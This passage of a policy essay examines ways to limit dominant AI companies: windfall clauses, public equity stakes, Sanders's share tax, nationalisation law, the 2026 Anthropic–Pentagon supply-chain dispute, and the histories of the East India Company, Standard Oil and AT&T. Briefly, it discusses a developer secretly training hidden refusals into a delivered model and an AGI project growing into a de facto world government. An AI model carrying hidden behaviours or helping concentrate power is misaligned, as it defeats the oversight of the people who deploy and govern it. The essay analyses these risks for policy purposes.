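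For American developers, Congress therefore has more influence over the minimum tax than other countries do. Even the full 15 percent would do little to support an excess-profits tax of 80 percent, because a company that managed to move its profits would still lower its tax rate on them by 65 percentage points. Nayebi (2025) warns in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* that countries competing for data centres and AI companies could keep the public's share low even as profits rise.

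### Promising a share in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a legally binding promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company might agree because it would gain goodwill immediately and thinks it is unlikely ever to have to pay. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company donates nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

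With world output at $120 trillion, the donations start at a profit of $120 billion a year. Alphabet's American profit in 2025 was $24.4 billion above that, so the company would have owed 1 percent of the excess, or about $244 million. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profit. It would still have more than $2 trillion a year to invest, so the clause would do much more to share the benefits of dominance than to prevent it.

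A company could also escape the clause by never signing it or by changing its terms. OpenAI made a related promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the limits when it reorganised in 2025. A contract with outside beneficiaries who could sue would be harder to change, but a politically dominant company could ignore a court ruling.

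### The share proposals of 2026

OpenAI's paper of 6 April 2026, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, also proposed a public wealth fund, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports. AI companies would provide some of the national fund's initial money. The fund would invest in those companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, much as Alaska pays its residents a dividend from oil revenue, according to The Next Web (2026). The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

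On 5 June, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares under the plan being discussed, and Anthropic was not taking part. Later that month, Trump said a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the plan had no legal mechanism.

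The administration had already taken 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025 by converting government grants into shares, and Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware. An AI developer that needs government permission or contracts could face similar pressure to agree to give up shares.

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting a more specific plan, in which each leading AI company would give the government 5 percent of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). At the first-day closing price, 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth about $85 billion, or four to five days of federal spending. Altman had first raised a government stake with the administration in early 2025. The report came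 days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so OpenAI may have wanted official goodwill. Ethan Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, introduced a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in shares. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million of annual receipts from AI, including model developers and data centre owners. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

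According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a $7 trillion fund could start by paying out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, which is more than $1,000 for everyone in America. If the money came from company dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, because the fund would own half their shares. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together made $414 billion in US profit in 2025. The fund would probably have to sell shares to cover much of the payout, which would shrink the public's stake.

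A tax paid in new shares doesn't directly slow the company, because it takes none of the company's cash. If a company with 100 shares issues another 100 to the fund, the fund owns half of it. But investors who fear a second levy will pay less for new shares. If they were certain that the state would again take half, the company would have to sell a stake twice as large to raise the same money.

David Sacks called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned that public stakes could lead to nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Amodei has supported taxes conditionally. In his June essay, he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale, governments would probably have to support many people's incomes, and could pay for this with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes.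 He did not suggest using taxes to keep companies small.

None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. No leading AI developer is known to have given the government shares, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. A presidential order of February 2025 called for a national wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, says in Leddy's article that a president can't create one by order.

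### Money without control

A passive stake gives the public a share of a company's profit without changing who makes the decisions. The government holds such a stake in Intel. It has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A passive stake in Anthropic would leave the founders with a majority of the votes on most matters, and the public would earn more if the company became dominant.

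Sanders's bill is an exception, because a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought harmed the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The government would then decide how the company behaves as well as share its profits, which brings the plan closer to nationalisation.

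In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, Scott Stanford objects that all these proposals leave the shares with the government. Giving shares directly to citizens would avoid that, but control would stay with whoever had it before, because millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together and many would sell.

### A state that needs the company to succeed

A state that depends on AI profits has less reason to restrain the companies that earn them. A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion and gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). DeHaven adds that the government also buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them, so it can't be a neutral regulator of a company it partly owns.

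A government that relies on a company's payments may try to protect it, even without owning shares in it. In 1998, American cigarette companies agreed to make annual payments to most of the states, to settle claims over the cost of treating smokers. Five years later, an Illinois court told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a judgment. Many states asked the court to reduce the bond, because they feared that the company would go bankrupt and stop paying them.

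A profits tax creates some of the same dependence, since a 21 percent tax gives the state much the same interest in profits as a 21 percent non-voting stake. But a tax applies to rivals too, so the state loses little when customers move from one taxpayer to another, whereas a stake in one or two companies gives it a reason to favour them over their rivals.

The danger grows with the size of the stake. If a safety order reduced AI share prices by 20 percent, the government would lose $17 billion on a 5 percent stake in Anthropic, but $1.4 trillion on a $7 trillion fund, or about a fifth of annual federal spending.

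An independent fund with non-voting shares would weaken this incentive. Its managers would have no part in regulation, and a fixed rule would limit how much the government could spend from it. Singapore, for example, can spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves, according to Nayebi. If the $7 trillion fund paid out 3 percent of its value each year, a 20 percent fall in its value would cut the annual payment by $42 billion, from $210 billion to $168 billion. That would strain the budget, but it would be much easier to absorb than the full $1.4 trillion fall.

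Norway goes further and invests its oil fund only abroad, so the fund gains nothing when the government is lenient with a Norwegian company. An American fund full of AI shares could become less dependent on AI companies by gradually selling those shares and buying shares in other industries, though the public would miss some of the gains if AI companies kept growing. Even if the fund were independent, voters could still defend their dividend. In Alaska, Governor Bill Walker cut the oil dividend by about half in 2016 and became deeply unpopular. Americans who received $1,000 a year from AI companies might be just as hostile to a regulator who threatened that payment.

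Competition policy can also conflict with the public's income. Nayebi models how productive AI must become before the state can pay for a transfer worth 11 percent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each adult. If the state receives 14.5 percent of the income from AI, automated tasks must become 5.6 times as productive as they are today. If it receives a third, the figure falls to 3.2. Receiving all of it would lower the figure only to about 1.6, so most of the reduction comes well before full nationalisation.

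Market concentration also lowers the requirement in this model, because fewer sellers make larger profits for the state to share. With the same costs and capture rate, and a demand elasticity of 1, the requirement is 5.1 for four equal companies and 3.4 for a monopoly. These numbers are unrealistic because the formula treats a monopolist's pure profit as equal to the economy's entire output. But the direction of the effect is plausible, so a government could lose revenue by breaking up a leading AI company.

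Nayebi's model measures only how easily the state could fund the transfer, and Nayebi does not conclude that monopoly is better. Nayebi argues separately that concentration makes customers and governments dependent on a few suppliers and keeps new companies out. If competition drives AI profits down, most of the gain goes to customers as lower prices, and the state can still tax that gain as customers' profits and wages rise.

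## Compulsion, seizure and nationalisation

A government that can't restrain an AI company through lawsuits, safety rules or taxes can still give it orders or take it over. Nationalisation transfers the company's ownership to the state. In soft nationalisation, private owners keep the company, but the state directs it through contracts, orders and conditions.

### Would the state act in time?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It rates a private company as the least likely kind of project to do so, because the company's home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control once the company is clearly becoming too powerful. The threat of a takeover might be enough. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of the far future, made an early version of the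 argument more than a decade before. He expected governments to see the military importance of advanced AI as it came closer, and to build it themselves or take over the leading private projects.

The United States government would rarely need soldiers to compel an AI company, because the company's managers live within reach of the police, and its banks and electricity suppliers obey court orders. If it did need soldiers, it has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, far more than a company's security guards could resist.

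The argument assumes that officials notice the danger, agree on a response and act before the company can resist. They may struggle to notice a danger that comes from a model the company uses only internally. A listed company must publish its revenue, but not what its unreleased models can do. Since June 2026, Anthropic has promised the American government earlier access to important new models, which would help, but only with the models Anthropic chooses to show.

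Officials may also disagree about how to treat an AI company. On 2 September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company was "back on the right side". The next day, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, posted that Anthropic was still a national security risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Deciding to seize a company would be even harder, since many voters would own its shares and many agencies would use its products.

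How long officials have to act depends on how fast the company grows. Suppose Anthropic's value added starts at $34 billion a year. It would reach current federal spending, about $7 trillion, in 2.3 years if it grew tenfold annually, in 6 years at 2.4-fold and in 10 years at 70 percent. Even then the company would have no army, so it could outspend the government well before it could defy the government's orders. The export order of June 2026 showed that the government can also act much faster than any company has grown.

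The argument is weakest if AI suddenly begins to improve itself very quickly. Officials might then have only weeks to respond to something they don't understand. Forethought still expects the government to intervene in a private project, but in haste and without involving other countries.

### Legal means, from mild to total

The mildest way for the American government to direct a company is to set conditions on what it buys from that company. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A company can refuse such a condition and lose the contract.

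Blacklisting goes further, because it also stops other contractors from using the company's products in government work. Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a "supply-chain risk". Congress passed the first in 2010, out of concern that adversaries could use suppliers to sabotage military computer systems, and the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. Neither stops a blacklisted company from selling to ordinary businesses.

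The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. A developer short of compute would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. But the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its usual terms of sale, so it is unclear whether the Act could force a developer to provide a model without its normal restrictions. The Act once allowed the government to seize property too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

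Some narrower seizure powers remain. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill a compulsory order for the armed forces. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can take control of communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Both laws require compensation. Their drafters had factories and telegraph lines in mind, and a court might not accept that an AI model is a plant or a communications facility.

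A government can get most of the control of ownership by combining milder measures. It could station inspectors permanently inside a developer, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, require approval for large training runs, and demand a say in senior appointments. This soft nationalisation avoids the cost and legal difficulty of buying the company, and it can grow gradually. The export order of June 2026 and the screening of OpenAI's users that followed were steps towards it.

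The president's power to go further without Congress is limited. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a planned strike. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this power in 1947. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* on 2 June that the seizure was unlawful, because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president goes against its wishes.

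*Youngstown* doesn't stop Congress from authorising a takeover, and Congress can act quickly in a crisis. In July 2008, it gave a new regulator power to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies. The regulator used that power less than six weeks later.

### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. This normally means the market price. Courts disregard any fall in the price caused by the plan to seize the property, so the government can't announce a takeover and then pay the reduced share price.

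Buying a company worth $1 trillion would cost the government about 52 days of federal spending. Buying Anthropic, at the $1.7 trillion implied by its first-day closing price, would cost about 89 days. That amount is enormous but not impossible, since Congress approved a relief package of about $2.2 trillion in March 2020. Borrowing $1.7 trillion at 4 percent interest would cost $68 billion a year, about twice Anthropic's estimated value added. The government would also take on the company's long-term compute contracts.

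The government could buy a company more cheaply by restricting its sales first, because it rarely has to compensate shareholders when regulation reduces a company's value. A court might recognise the purpose of the restrictions if the purchase followed soon after. Bernie Sanders's proposed tax would take half of each company's shares without payment, if the courts accepted it as a tax.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

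In 2026, the American government used or threatened to use several of these measures against Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using the company's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon was evidently content with them at the time, since it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

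In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

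Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

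Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all work for the military and supply Anthropic with compute, so enforcing his order literally could have shut Anthropic down.

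Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on both supply-chain statutes, and challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

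In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. Michael had justified the designation by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them, and that Hegseth had no authority to impose a wider boycott. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

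The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

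The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's finding about installed models doesn't fully address this fear, because a company could train a hidden refusal into a model before delivering it. Outside testers and the Pentagon test each new model before it is used, but no test can rule out every hidden behaviour.

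The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

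The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Elected governments decide how to fight wars, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. This argument justifies buying from another supplier, but not stopping a cloud company from selling Anthropic the compute to serve civilian customers.

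### Who needed whom

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies had models that were nearly as good. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved to other suppliers by early September, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often. In October, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact. It was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

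Both men had reasons to play down the loss. Michael had led the negotiations, and Palantir sells the Pentagon the system that used Claude. One official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes on a home computer what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the government's software, which didn't allow agents or access to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

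Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon was a small customer. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, an amount Anthropic took in every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The wider boycott was far more dangerous. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Its run-rate revenue still more than doubled between mid-February and early April. But Lin suspended the measures after a month, so this growth doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived full enforcement.

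The Pentagon still doesn't have unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic has lost the Pentagon's business. But the company and the government kept some ties. In April the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it.

The result might have been different if Anthropic had been two years ahead of its rivals. The Pentagon would have lost much more by excluding the company, so Anthropic would have had more leverage in an ordinary negotiation, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to use compulsion. A long lead therefore makes a company better able to refuse a contract but also more likely to face seizure.

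### What a government can take, and what can leave

Data centres are the easiest assets to seize, because they can't move. But Anthropic owns few of them, so a government that nationalised Anthropic would mainly get contracts to rent them. To use the buildings and chips, it would have to seize them from companies such as Amazon and Google, or persuade those companies to keep renting them out.

A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and officials with a warrant could copy them in a day. American courts treat trade secrets as property, so the government would have to pay for them. But the weights don't improve by themselves and open-weight models catch up within months, so a government that took only the weights would probably own an ordinary model within a year. Patents are even easier to take, because a federal statute already lets the government use any patented invention without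 permission, and the owner can only sue for reasonable payment. But developers keep most of their valuable methods secret instead of patenting them, and much of that knowledge is in researchers' heads.

Researchers can resign. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California, where many of them live, doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. The standard federal pay scale stops below $200,000, far less than even junior research scientists earn at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could avoid that limit by having a contractor run the project, as it does at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. But higher pay wouldn't keep researchers who objected to the takeover, and foreign researchers could go home.

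Suppose a government seizes a developer that is four months ahead of its closest rival, and the upheaval sets its research back six months. The government then owns the second-best laboratory, two months behind that rival. It could prevent this by taking over all the leading American developers at once, but that would cost several times as much, and Chinese developers could still catch up.

Property abroad is also hard to seize. Foreign courts generally don't enforce another state's seizure of assets in their territory, so the old owners could keep overseas offices, bank accounts and data centres. Two of the most important suppliers, ASML and TSMC, are outside American jurisdiction, although American export rules and diplomatic pressure can influence them.

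### Earlier takeovers

Past takeovers went more smoothly when the staff and equipment stayed where they were. The table includes the steel seizure for comparison.

| Takeover | Authority | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American railways, 1917 | A 1916 law on army funding | 26 months | Returned to the owners |
| American telephones, 1918 | A resolution of Congress | 12 months | Returned to the owners |
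| American steel mills, 1952 | None, according to the Supreme Court | 8 weeks | Returned to the owners |
| Iranian oil, 1951 | An Iranian law | About 3 years until foreign companies came back | Iran kept formal ownership, and a foreign consortium ran production |

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways at the end of December 1917, when wartime traffic had jammed the lines to the eastern ports. The government ran competing railways as one system and paid the owners rent based on their average income over three earlier years. Railway unions wanted it to keep the lines after the war, but Congress returned them in March 1920. The government had lost more than $1 billion, largely because wages and other costs had risen faster than the rates it charged.

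The US government took over the telephone network in the summer of 1918 and put it under Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted public ownership, but AT&T's managers kept running it. Burleson raised long-distance rates and introduced a charge for installing telephones, and the company got its business back a year later with the higher prices in place. A government that took over an AI developer might also have to leave the existing managers in charge because nobody else understood the business.

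A state that nationalises a company can lose the experts who ran it, as Iran did. In 1951, it nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which was majority-owned by the British government. The company withdrew its British staff, and Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil. Iran had the wells and the world's largest refinery, but few tankers and few buyers. Its oil production fell from about 240 million barrels in 1950 to about 11 million in 1952. American and British intelligence then helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in August 1953. Under a 1954 agreement, Iran remained the formal owner, but a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry and took half the profit. Anglo-Iranian got a 40 percent share of the consortium.

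An AI company couldn't organise a boycott of the United States like the one Britain organised against Iran. But a smaller country that nationalised an American developer's local branch could lose access to new models, chips and engineers within weeks, and the US government might well support the company.

### The case for nationalisation

Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, argued in *Politico* in 2023 that nationalisation was the only way to control AI. Supporters of this view think private companies face too much pressure from competitors and investors to be careful with such a dangerous technology. A state that owned the leading developers could slow all of them down at once, whereas private companies that agreed to slow down would face antitrust suits. The state could also protect the developers' models from theft and spend the profits on the public.

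Forethought gives a more political reason. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance as a way to control political power. If a private company builds AGI, the company's chief executive or governing bodies will probably control it. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AGI is powerful enough. Democratic government at least has long practice at restraining powerful people.

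But Forethought would rather have a coalition of democracies than a single state, because other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It suggests giving each member a fixed, weighted vote. One vote per country would give around a hundred small countries each at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States, while one vote per person would let a country gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. The arrangement would also expire after a set number of years and have to be renegotiated. Forethought holds these views weakly and considers just one scenario, in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it turns into a world government.

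### The case against it

Opponents of nationalisation, such as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, expect a state monopoly to innovate more slowly than competing companies and fear that officials would use AI for surveillance or political advantage. The Pentagon dispute gives some support to this fear, since the demand that Anthropic resisted involved surveillance and weapons. If the government had owned Anthropic, the company could not have refused, and the public might never have learned of the disagreement.

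Nationalisation would also remove the separation between the regulator and the company. A government that owned the main developer would judge the safety of its own models and have all the financial conflicts of interest that come with a large public stake. If it merged the leading developers into one project, it would end the competition that has been cutting prices and shortening each developer's lead over its rivals.

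Other governments might respond dangerously to nationalisation, because a national project would look like a weapon, whereas a company's foreign customers can at least hope that it wants to keep selling to them. Forethought warns that countries left out of a national project might steal its models, neglect safety in their hurry to catch up, or even attack it. Forethought therefore recommends giving these countries a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project won't threaten their sovereignty.

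In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative, the open global investment model. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government, and investors and governments around the world could buy shares. Foreigners who owned part of the project would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect, but thinks it is more inclusive than a national project like the Manhattan Project, and more practical than a new international organisation if AGI comes soon.

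His model depends on the host government not seizing the company, so he calls for measures to reduce that risk. The model also requires stronger corporate governance. Anthropic's share sale fits part of the plan, because people in many countries can now profit from its growth. But its founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, so the new shareholders have gained income but hardly any control. Poorer countries could afford few shares in any case.

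Amodei distrusts both governments and companies. In a January 2026 essay, he called for "bright red lines" against governments' abuse of AI, even in democracies, and said that AI companies, including his own, might also misuse its power. He wants public oversight of companies and legal limits on governments. This position leaves Anthropic in private hands, as his critics can point out, but it is consistent with what Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute, when the company refused two uses of its model and asked a court to protect it from retaliation.

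### Who holds the power afterwards

Nationalisation transfers concentrated power to the state without dispersing it. If the American government took over a dominant AI company, control would pass from the founders and the trust to the president or an agency, within a government that already has the army, the police and the tax system. In 1858, for example, the British Crown took over the East India Company's rule of India.

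The design of a takeover therefore matters at least as much as who owns the shares. Congress could let one agency hold the model weights and require another to approve their use, with appeals to a court. It could also set an end date. The law governing the wartime railways required the government to return them within 21 months of the peace treaty's ratification. The government obeyed, partly because controlling the railways had not given it the power to ignore Congress. Advanced AI might give a government that power, so Congress would need to write the limits into the law that authorised the takeover.

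## What limited earlier dominant companies

Several companies have dominated a large market, and one, the East India Company, came to rule most of India. Their histories show which limits took effect, how long those limits took and how much of each company survived. Where possible, this section gives a company's size as revenue relative to GDP, which overstates its share of the economy.

### The East India Company

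The English East India Company received a royal monopoly on trade with Asia in 1600. It imported spices, textiles and later tea, and hired troops to guard its trading posts. In 1757 those troops defeated the Nawab of Bengal, who ruled India's richest province, and in 1765 the weakened Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* puts its army at 250,000 by the early nineteenth century. The Lowy Institute gives a lower figure of nearly 200,000 for 1803, still twice the size of the British army. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two-thirds of the subcontinent.

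The East India Company was politically dominant in Bengal. A Mughal grant of 1717 had exempted the Company's trade from duties, and its officers illegally used the exemption for their own private trade. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) describes how successive nawabs tried to enforce the grant's terms, and how the Company's directors admitted the abuse but did not stop it. After 1757 no nawab could make the Company obey. But it had won its dominance in battle, with the help of Bengali bankers who paid it more than £4 million to remove the nawab, so it is not an example of dominance through lawful sales.

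In Britain, the Company was very large but never dominant in this sense. Goods from the East Indies, including those imported by private traders, made up about 22 percent of British imports in 1784–86, based on figures from the economic historian Ralph Davis. At one time, duties on the Company's imports provided a tenth of the government's revenue.

The first limit at home was a tax. In 1769 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year and to keep its dividend at or below 12.5 percent. Then its finances collapsed. Its share price crashed, a famine in Bengal killed between one and ten million people, and American boycotts helped leave 18 million pounds of tea unsold in its London warehouses. In 1772 it asked the government for help.

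Parliament used the Company's request for a loan to take some control of it. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million, limited its dividend to 6 percent until it repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act. The Act put a governor-general and council in charge of the Company's Indian territories, with Parliament naming three of the five members, and let ministers read the Company's letters from India. Parliament had begun to regulate the Company eight years after the Company gained the right to Bengal's taxes, but it got such favourable terms only because the Company was short of money.

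Parliament took decades to remove the East India Company's powers. Many of its members owned the Company's shares, and in 1783 the House of Lords rejected a bill that would have put the Company under a parliamentary commission. Parliament passed a milder law the next year. The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped trading in 1833, but it kept governing. It had ruled Bengal for 93 years when Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown in 1858, after a major uprising in India.

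The East India Company never used its army against Britain. Its directors, shareholders and warehouses were in London, its officers were British, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter every couple of decades. It therefore had much more to lose by defying Parliament than by bargaining with it.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Within about ten years it controlled nine-tenths of American oil refining, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. It bought competitors, negotiated secret discounts from the railways and later controlled most of the pipelines.

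Standard Oil was still a small part of the American economy. Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, estimated that the whole oil industry, from drilling to retail, produced 1.7 percent of net national product in 1899 and 2 percent in 1909. Standard Oil's share must have been lower.

New oil fields weakened Standard Oil before the courts did. American production of crude oil more than tripled between 1899 and 1909, and much of the increase came from Texas, Oklahoma and California. Standard had no head start there, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew around the Texan wells. Demand was also moving from lamp oil, which Standard dominated, to petrol and fuel oil. By 1911 its share of refining had fallen to about 64 percent.

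Standard Oil could lose market share and still grow, because total output of refined products rose 2.2-fold between 1899 and 1909. If its share had fallen from 90 to 64 percent over that decade, its own output would still have grown by nearly 60 percent.

Breaking up Standard Oil through the courts took 21 years. Ohio sued in 1890, and two years later its supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners controlled the business. The partners eventually regrouped under a New Jersey company, because New Jersey allowed one company to own others. The federal government sued in 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard into more than thirty companies. Standard's shareholders received shares in all of them, so at first the same people owned the pieces, and Rockefeller became richer as the share prices rose.

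The break-up may still have helped newcomers. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that patenting in oil technologies rose afterwards by about 15 percent (margin of error 5 to 25 percent) compared with similar technologies outside the industry.

### AT&T

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. In 1974 it had about 85 percent of both local and long-distance service and 82 percent of the telephone equipment market. It employed a million people, and its revenue was 1.7 percent of GDP, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer. Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October 2026 was equivalent to less than 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of it came from abroad.

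Price regulation was the first lasting limit on AT&T (the government's 1918 takeover lasted only a year). State commissions set local rates, and from 1934 a federal agency supervised long-distance calls. This kept AT&T's profits down but left its monopoly in place.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department took AT&T's side. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had developed radar during the Second World War, and the company ran one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. With the department's support, AT&T had the case frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. The defence secretary later wrote that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation" (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). The case ended in January 1956 with a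 settlement much like one AT&T had suggested. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of other industries and license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge.

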